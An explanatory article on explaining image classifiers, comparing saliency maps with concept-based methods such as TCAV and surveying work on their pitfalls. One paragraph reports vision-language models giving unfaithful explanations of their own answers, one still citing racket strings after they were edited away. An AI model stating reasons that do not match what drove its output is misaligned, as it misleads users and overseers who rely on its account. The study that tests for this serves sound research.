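# Explaining image classifiers by recognised parts and concepts instead of highlighted pixels

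## Two ways to explain a label, by pixels and by parts

An image classifier is a program, here a neural network, that assigns an image one label, or class, from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, and no programmer writes the rule it uses to tell a cat from a fox, so people who depend on its labels often want to know what a given label is based on.

Researchers explain a classifier's label in two main ways. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat on a sofa "cat". One explanation is a saliency map, which redraws the picture with each pixel shaded by its estimated influence on the label. Here the area around the muzzle is bright and the sofa is dark. The other explanation is a short list of concepts, in this case whiskers, fur and pointed ears. Concepts are parts, materials, colours, textures or attributes that people can recognise and that recur across images.

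The example of explaining a cat label by the animal's whiskers goes back at least to a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals, offered funding for techniques that would let users understand AI systems and trust them to the right degree. The programme's manager, Gunning (2017), compared two outputs on a slide in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The output labelled "Today" was "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93. The output labelled "Tomorrow" added that the animal "has fur, whiskers, and claws", and then "It has this feature:", a line to be completed with part of the image. The slide was headed "What Are We Trying To Do?" and presented this kind of explanation as a goal the programme had yet to reach.

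### From pixels to a score

A colour photograph enters the network as three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network consists of layers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. If a layer computes *m* activations, researchers can treat the image as a point in a space of *m* dimensions, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Many of the classifiers in this field are convolutional networks (CNNs), whose layers slide small filters across the image. Such a layer produces a stack of grids, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long list.

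The last layer gives each class a raw score, its logit. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Most experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually with 1,000 classes. The classes are often narrower than everyday words, such as "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" rather than "cat". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) had to map labels like these to "cat" before comparing networks with people.

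The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who worked with a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. They begin with an easier case. If the cat logit were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A real network is far from a weighted sum. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a weighted sum approximates it, in the way a tangent approximates a curve, and the weights are the derivatives of the logit:

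$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of *w* gives the rate at which the cat logit would change if one colour value of one pixel changed very slightly. A pixel has three such entries. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest and ignore its sign, so that the brightness of the map at row *i* and column *j* is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

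where *k* runs over the three colours. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, yields all the derivatives at once. Nobody has to mark where the cat is.

The choice of the logit over the probability matters because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a logit of 4 for cat and 2 for dog. The probability of cat is then 0.88. If a change to the picture lowers the dog logit to 0 and leaves the cat logit alone, the probability of cat rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using logits in a related technique, generating images that score highly for a class, and they used logits for their maps too. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, instead test maps by their effect on probabilities,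 because they think these better reflect the model's output.

### What a bright muzzle leaves open

Because the formula drops the derivative's sign, it doesn't distinguish a pixel that would raise the cat logit by getting brighter from one that would lower it. The derivative also describes the effect of slight changes, whereas removing a cat's whiskers is a large change.

The more serious problem is that the map shows where the network found evidence but not which property it used. Whiskers, fur texture and colour all occupy the same pixels around the muzzle, and any of them could be what changed the logit. Geirhos and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on two versions of a cat picture. It gave the ordinary photograph a probability of 71.1% for "tabby cat". The researchers then replaced the cat's texture in the image with that of elephant skin but kept its outline. The network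 now gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three classes. A map that highlighted the animal's head would fit both labels equally well, even if the network had responded to a cat's head in the first picture and to grey, wrinkled skin in the second.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such hybrids. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time. Researchers long took this as good evidence that CNNs recognise things by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the elephant skin also carried colour and some local shape, and that it covered the background as well as the animal. They instead weakened one property at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

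A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts, it kept 28%, while a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

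That conclusion looks sound for local shape but a little less so for texture, because the treatment that removed texture was weaker. By the researchers' measures, with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the 80% may therefore come from the remaining texture. If the result carries over to the cat on the sofa, whiskers and ear tips are better candidates than fur for what the classifier relies on. A saliency map could not have settled the dispute.

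Elisha and colleagues describe saliency maps as still one of the dominant forms of visual explanation, but find no agreement on which question a map answers. "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" require different evidence. Fur texture may be what separates the two breeds, yet have no bearing on why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. If a map highlights a patch of fur without stating the comparison, a viewer can easily take it for an answer to the wrong question.

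### One picture or the whole class

Both kinds of explanation so far are local, meaning that they explain the label of one image. A global explanation describes how a model treats a whole class. Kim and colleagues show how hard it is to get a global explanation from saliency maps. If the ears are brighter in the map for one cat picture than in the map for another, someone who wants to know how important ears are to the class "cat" would have to look through many maps and form an impression. Each map would also show only the importance of the pixels that the ears happened to cover in that picture, rather than the importance of ears as a concept. In an experiment with people, Kim and colleagues also found that saliency maps failed to convey which concept a network was using.

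Concepts make it easier to explain a classifier's behaviour across many images, because the same concept can appear in all of them. For example, one can measure how the cat logit responds to whiskers across a thousand photographs, even though the whiskers sit at different pixels in each. TCAV, the method Kim and colleagues propose, does this for concepts that a user defines with example pictures.

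Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) think a concept is hard to define precisely. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, they instead set three requirements for a concept, without claiming that the list is complete.

- *Meaningfulness.* An example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it a similar meaning. A single brown pixel fails. A cut-out patch with whiskers passes.
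- *Coherency.* Examples of the concept look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. Whisker patches should resemble each other more than they resemble patches of ear.
- *Importance.* The concept has to be present if the model is to classify members of the class correctly.

Meaningfulness and coherency depend on how people see the pictures, so a questionnaire can test both. Importance depends on the model, and its definition strictly requires a concept to be necessary for the label. If a cat has its face in a food bowl, its whiskers are hidden, but a decent classifier may still label it "cat" from the ears and tail. Whiskers are then unnecessary for that picture, even if they help in others. In practice, Ghorbani and colleagues use a weaker measure of importance, the share of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved a little towards the concept.

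### In the image, in the network, in the label

The statement "The classifier labelled this a cat because of its whiskers" claims that the photograph contains whiskers, that the network represents whiskers, and that the label depends on them. Anyone can check the first claim by looking at the photograph. The second means that the network's activations differ in a regular way between pictures with whiskers and pictures without. The third means that the cat logit would fall if the whiskers were missing. It is a mistake to treat evidence that a network represents a part as evidence that the label depends on it.

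Researchers usually test whether a layer represents a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, lists reasons why success proves no more than that. The probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept, later layers may never use the information, and a probe with enough capacity can score well by exploiting noise.

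Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, observed this in skin-cancer classifiers by pasting the image of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network on pictures without the lens and another on pictures in which 40% of the melanomas had it, so the second learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. They then showed both networks pictures with the lens and estimated how much of the variation in each layer's activations the lens accounted for, after controlling for other concepts and the diagnosis. Early layers of both networks encoded the lens, as expected for a plainly visible object. The lens's share of the variation faded out several layers before the end in the network trained without it, but stayed large up to the logits in the other.

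Rane and colleagues tested the clean network on sets of pictures in which the lens and melanoma appeared together more and more often. The probe's score for the lens rose with that correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts on their list. The lens was absent from the network's training pictures, so the network could not have learned to rely on it, and the probe's score reflected a pattern in the test pictures. Rane and colleagues' own method kept the lens's share below 1% in the last two layers.

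A probe can miss information that a network uses, as well as find information that it doesn't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them, to count black shapes on a grid. To test which activations the count depended on, they copied activations from one picture's run into another's and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from the patches that held the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same patches, yet swapping their activations could change the answer from one to two. The study covers a single network on toy images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

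The argument over texture has the same structure. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that they could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its labels reflected. For example, a network can label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant even though its later layers contain information about the cat's shape.

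To show that a label depends on a part, researchers have to change the part, in the image or in the activations, and see what happens to the label. But painting out a cat's whiskers leaves a smear, and networks perform poorly on pictures unlike those they trained on, as Geirhos and colleagues warn about silhouettes and line drawings. If the cat logit drops, the cause may be the smear rather than the missing whiskers.

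### Explaining a finished classifier, or building a different one

The methods above try to explain a finished classifier. The alternative is to build one that has to work through recognisable concepts from the start. DARPA wanted both, and in its call it suggested changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, replacing them with more structured models, or treating a finished network as a black box and fitting a simpler approximation to it.

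Kim and colleagues point out that starting again takes a lot of resources for anyone who already has a classifier that works well, and DARPA saw a tension between accuracy and explainability. Explaining the existing classifier takes fewer, but the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't closely match what the model computes, however plausible people find it. A concept bottleneck model removes part of this worry because it scores named concepts first and computes the label from those scores. The label therefore depends by design on a score called "whiskers", for example, but we still need to test whether that score responds to whiskers.

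Multimodal chatbots, which take images as well as text, can simply be asked to explain a label, and might answer "because it has whiskers". That explanation is generated text and may not describe the computation behind the label. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) asked six such models about 300 pictures, used an image editor to alter the features each model had cited, and asked again. One model cited the strings as its reason for identifying a racket. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. A model passed only if its new answer and new reason both fitted the altered picture, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60. A model could still pass if it called a car without headlights a car, as long as it stopped citing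 the headlights. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence that the stated reason was unfaithful, and a pass only as a lack of such evidence.

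## How TCAV scores the stripes of a zebra

Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) using the example of a zebra's stripes. Stripes are an obvious feature for a classifier to use, so they are a good test case for a method that measures how concepts influence labels. An analyst picks a trained network, a class such as "zebra" and a concept such as "striped", and TCAV returns a score between 0 and 1. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes or have a label in its training data.

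### From pictures of stripes to a direction

The analyst first collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The sets can be small. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which make each picture a point in that layer's activation space. Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary. With two activations the boundary would be a line, and with three a plane. The concept vector is the boundary's normal, a perpendicular arrow, pointing to the striped side and scaled to a length of 1. Kim and colleagues write it $v_C^l$, for concept *C* at layer *l*.

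This linear classifier is a probe, so its accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer represents the concept. In the networks Kim and colleagues studied, probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate towards the later layers.

To check that the concept vectors represented the intended concepts, the researchers sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", women in neckties ranked highest. These results are reassuring, but they also show that a concept vector can capture anything its example pictures have in common, whether or not the analyst intended it.

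### From a direction to a score

Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at layer *l* for a zebra photograph *x*, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which computes the logit of class *k* from them. The next step is to calculate how fast the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the concept vector. This rate is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

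The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each activation. Its dot product with the concept vector gives the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the direction of that vector. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but with respect to each pixel.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which this derivative is positive:

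$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

Here is an invented example. A layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the boundary between striped and random pictures is the line $0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2 = 2$. The concept vector is then (0.8, 0.6). Five zebra photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Dot product with (0.8, 0.6) | Positive? |
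|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| 5 | (−4, 1) | −3.2 + 0.6 = −2.6 | no |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. The derivatives average −0.26, so a small step towards stripes in all five photographs would lower the zebra logit on average, even though a score of 0.8 suggests that stripes help. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take size into account.

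A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept nearly always raises the logit. If the score is near 0, the step almost never raises it, usually because the logit falls. A concept with no consistent effect scores about 0.5, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the concept is irrelevant. Like a saliency map, the score reflects only the effect of slight changes, not what would happen if the zebra had no stripes.

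### The dotted zebra

A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of pictures. An analyst can therefore compute a vector, and a score, for a "concept" that consists of random pictures. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures but a new random set each time. A t-test then compares the mean of the resulting scores, $\bar{T}$, with 0.5:

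$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* the number of runs. The comparison is with 0.5 because a random arrow is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. If *t* is far enough from zero in either direction, the concept passes.

Running more tests raises the expected number of false alarms, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divide by two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. That seems lenient, since their chart for ping-pong balls alone covers four concepts at ten layers of one network.

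At one middle layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the vectors from that layer failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture.

With 500 runs, even a tiny effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 gives a *t* of about 3.4, which is statistically significant, though few people would call the concept important. Because every run uses the same concept pictures, the test also cannot detect a poor choice of pictures.

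### Arms, aprons and ping-pong balls

Related concepts tend to have similar vectors. For example, a vector that separates brown hair from random pictures will largely represent hair in general, as will one for black hair. Relative TCAV addresses this by replacing the random pictures with pictures of related concepts. To get a relative vector for stripes, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. The other steps stay the same.

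A relative score is meaningful only as a comparison between concepts. With two concepts, swapping them reverses the concept vector, so their scores add up to 1 unless some derivatives are exactly zero. When they do, one concept scores at least 0.5 even if the network relies on neither.

Kim and colleagues applied relative TCAV to GoogLeNet and to Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier. As expected, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results were less comfortable. The concept "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, and "female" was highly relevant to "apron". For "ping-pong ball", they compared pictures of people from four ethnic groups and found a link to one of them, which they call only "a particular race". Neither network had classes for gender or ethnicity.

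Such a surprising result could be an artifact of TCAV, but that is less likely when a different method agrees with it. Google engineers had earlier generated an image that strongly activated a network's dumbbell neuron, and it showed a dumbbell with an arm attached. Stock and Cisse reported the link between ping-pong balls and ethnicity in 2017. Kim and colleagues cite no comparable support for the apron result. If the network does use arms as evidence of dumbbells, the most likely reason is its training photographs, since people often photograph dumbbells while someone is lifting them. Comparing the dumbbell logit on photographs with and without an arm would be a more direct test of whether the network uses the arm.

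The scores also varied by layer. The signal for ethnicity grew stronger towards the output, while texture influenced the zebra label in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues treat scores from layers near the output as evidence of a more direct influence on the label. They also compared TCAV scores with the behaviour of networks trained on captioned photographs, for which they could estimate the right answer, and found a close match.

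### An eye disease graded too high

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can threaten sight. Kim and colleagues examined a network that graded it using photographs of the back of the eye, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors grade it by signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment, and each of these signs can serve as a concept.

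For level 4, the scores agreed with medical practice, with high scores for the signs that doctors look for and a low score for one that is irrelevant to that level. For level 1, mild disease, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a type of aneurysm labelled HMA, which is more common at level 2. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA for level 1.

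This surprising score points to a problem in the model, because the network's mistakes are independent evidence that it confuses the two levels. But the score doesn't explain why the network calls mild cases moderate. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the logit for mild disease, which on its own would make the network more likely to call a case mild. The network would call mild cases moderate if HMA raised the logit for moderate disease even more, but TCAV discards the sizes of the two derivatives, which one would need to compare to check this.

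### Which pictures of stripes?

Anyone can define a concept for TCAV by collecting pictures, and the result depends on which pictures they collect. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They took a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and computed vectors for 32 concepts twice, from two standard collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They then compared each pair of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and 0.006 for "bag", and it averaged 0.078 over all 32 concepts. The vectors still detected their concepts reasonably well within their own collections, because in a space with many dimensions, vectors that point in very different directions can detect the same concept.

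Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different make-up of the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Different vectors can still give the same score, because the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, found that the scores can change considerably too. Using bird photographs, they computed two vectors for each of ten attributes. For the first, they compared all birds that had the attribute with all birds that lacked it. For the second, they made the comparison within each species and then averaged the results, so that the vector would be less likely to represent the species in which the attribute is common. For some attributes and classes, the two vectors gave quite different shares of positive derivatives.

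The choice of random pictures also matters. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for medical concepts in a melanoma classifier. With random pictures as the counterexamples, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues attributed this to the counterexamples that the two concepts shared, and concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores.

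Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks can detect the concepts. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" makes sense if the network recognises the bed and infers the bedroom from it, which is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They measured difficulty by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or scene is. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain something above those that don't. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that researchers often use for concept-based explanations, and 37.5% for the scene classes. One related method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, which all scored lower.

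The comparison is slightly biased against the concepts, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. However, using features from a scene network made no significant difference, and TCAV also uses only a linear classifier to find a concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data, and concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They admit that this advice is hard to follow because few collections have concept labels. The advice also makes TCAV less appealing, since 30 pictures from a search engine may not resemble the training data at all.

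"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" suggests using no more than 32 concepts in an explanation, based on a study with 125 people. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when given a list of 8, and 57% when given a list of 32. The study used weighted lists of concepts rather than TCAV scores, but a reader faces much the same task when an analyst charts dozens of TCAV scores.

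### Red triangles

When two concepts usually appear together, a vector for one may also represent the other. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. They demonstrated it with artificial pictures of small coloured shapes, in which they controlled which properties occurred together. One class was "striped triangles" of any colour. In the first version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for this class across several layers. In another version, only triangles could be red, and "red" also got a high score.

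Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so they doubt it was using red. But those results don't rule it out, because everything red in this version of the data was a triangle, and a network could have treated red as extra evidence and still made no mistakes. Showing the network a red striped square would be a better test. The analyst cannot tell from the score whether the network responds to red or the vector for red partly represents triangles.

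A vector can encode location in the same way. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors from pictures with stripes on the left got high scores, while vectors from pictures with stripes on the right often got scores no different from chance.

A concept vector can also be wrong even when the example pictures are well balanced, because the direction in which a linear classifier best separates the examples is not always the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose that stripes raise $a_1$, while brightness raises $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally. The classifier then detects stripes best by computing $a_1 - a_2$, which cancels the brightness, so the concept vector points along (1, −1). Suppose also that the network's zebra logit is $-2a_2$, which falls with brightness. Its gradient is (0, −2), and the dot product with (1, −1) is positive for every picture, so stripes get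 the maximum score of 1 even though they have no effect on the logit.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) identifies this problem, calls such unrelated signals distractors, and proposes "pattern-based" vectors as a fix. A common version, which Schnoor and colleagues also use, is the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the other pictures. If both sets are equally bright, this gives (1, 0) in the example, and the derivative is correctly zero. If the striped pictures are brighter, the vector still includes brightness.

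Rane and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is scoring concepts one at a time. Their method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts at once and credits any overlap to the strongest contributor. In a further test of the skin-cancer network that relied on the microscope lens, they added timestamps, which the network had never seen in training, and made them appear together with the lens more and more often. The timestamp's share of the total importance varied between 0.5% and 11% with standard concept vectors, was about 9% with pattern-based ones, and stayed below 1% with ICON.

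ICON needs pictures labelled for every concept on the list, which takes much more work than collecting pictures of stripes. It can report how much of the variation the list leaves unexplained, so an analyst can see that an important concept may be missing. But if red and triangles always occur together, no way of dividing up the variation can separate them, and someone has to make new pictures in which they appear separately.

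### Layers that disagree

An analyst has to choose a layer to test, and the choice can reverse the result. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks for coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at both layers, so their accuracy was no reason to trust one result over the other. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the scores at a late layer suggested that stripes favour both "tiger" and "leopard", while the scores at earlier layers suggested that neither class was sensitive to stripes.

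Contradictions like these occur in a minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues checked whether the significant scores for each pair of concept and class fell on the same side of the chance level at different layers. In the ResNet-50, the layers were evenly split for 2.1% of the pairs, and at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest for 14%. For the networks trained on shapes, the figures were 5.5% and 23%.

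Nicolson and colleagues also proved that two vectors at different layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a function of a very particular form, which is unlikely in a real network. They think vectors at different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and advise analysts to test several layers, check that related concepts are as similar as expected, and plot where in the image a vector is sensitive. They do not see these flaws as a reason to give up concept vectors. When scores agree across layers, each layer serves as a repeated test, and analysts can use vectors for the left and right of an image to check whether position affects the network's output.

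In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove the disagreement between layers. They note that "dotted" and "zigzagged" still get high scores for zebras at some layers. They combine the vectors from all layers into one, then translate it back into each layer's activations. This makes the scores vary less from layer to layer. However, training directly penalises differences between the layers' scores, so the agreement is partly built in and is weak evidence that the scores are right. If Nicolson and colleagues are correct that layers represent different aspects of stripes, the combined vector may also hide a real difference.

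### Photographs on the borderline

TCAV scores can also change when an analyst repeats the same analysis with new random pictures, for example from 0.7 to 0.5. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that using ten times as many random pictures reduces the variance of the concept vector to about a tenth. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the vectors became more stable.

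Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose derivative is very close to zero. A tiny change in the vector flips the derivative's sign, which changes that photograph's entire vote. They therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores, much as Kim and colleagues did.

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with this advice. Smaller sets make each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They would use all the pictures for one vector and replace the yes-or-no votes with graded ones. If $S_i$ is the derivative for photograph *i*, and $\tau_i$ is its standard error, meaning how much it would typically vary with a different sample of example pictures, one version of their score is

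$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where *m* is the number of photographs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Under their assumptions, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

If every derivative in the table of five zebras has a standard error of 1, the votes become 0.79, 0.54, 0.58, 0.58 and nearly 0. The score drops from 0.8 to 0.50, mainly because three of the four positive derivatives were close to zero. With a standard error of 0.01, four votes would return to 1 and the fifth to 0, which would bring the score back to 0.8. The repair therefore accounts for how certain each sign is, but a large, certain effect still counts no more than a small, certain one.

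Another setting of the method, which matches the average score of the many-runs approach, had the lowest variance of the four methods tested on bird photographs. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed. Schnoor and colleagues add that graded votes cannot correct a vector that partly represents something other than the intended concept, such as a species of bird.

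## What saliency maps told people about captioned cabs

The TCAV scores of an ordinary classifier are hard to check because nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore trained networks for which they could estimate this. They used the same networks to test whether saliency maps help people correctly judge what a network relies on.

The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both. Kim and colleagues made four versions of the data with different noise levels and trained one network on each. The noise level is the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaces the correct caption. At 0% the captions are always right, and at 100% they are useless for identifying what the picture shows.

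The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relies on the caption should do badly. All four networks still recognised cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise level, presumably because a network trained on unreliable captions has to learn what a cucumber looks like.

The TCAV test used two concept vectors for each class, one computed from pictures of the class and the other from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores closely matched the accuracy results. The picture concept scored high for cabs, and its score for cucumbers rose as the captions became noisier.

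Kim and colleagues call the accuracy results an approximate ground truth, and the approximation is weakest at 0% noise. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can recognise a cab from the picture alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one. Showing it a cab captioned "cucumber" would test more directly whether it relies more on the picture or the caption.

### Fifty people and 120 maps

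To test saliency maps, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used only the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, on ten-point scales. Workers also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

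Workers shown the maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers with six tasks each make 300 answers, and guessing on that many would usually give between 44% and 56% correct. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one. For cabs, workers who saw maps of the 0% network thought the caption mattered more, and those who saw maps of the 100% network noticed no difference. The second result is stronger evidence against the maps, because the captions were no help to that network.

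Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Checking a second kind of map would not have shown which answer was right either, because whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not.

The experiment covers two kinds of map and the two extreme noise levels, and no workers saw TCAV results. The researchers compared the TCAV scores as numbers, while the workers had to judge shaded pictures by eye. People could probably tell easily which of two scores is higher, so the 52% may partly reflect how hard it is to read maps, whose numbers can contain the right answer even if people can't see it.

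### Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

A simple gradient map shades each pixel by the derivative of the logit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can miss an important input. Their example is a function of one number:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a gradient map gives *x* no credit, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Similarly, once an image contains plenty of evidence for a cab, adding a little more may not change a classifier's output.

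Integrated gradients is their solution. It starts from a baseline $x'$, normally a black image, and fades in the photograph *x* step by step. The method averages each pixel's derivative over all the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

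Here *F* is the network's score for the class. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives 1, the change in the output. The values always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

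Completeness suggests a better way to read a map of a captioned cab, which is to add up the values over the caption and over the rest of the picture, then compare the two totals. Someone who judges by eye may notice a small, bright caption and overlook a large, faint cab with a bigger total.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, so the map of a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

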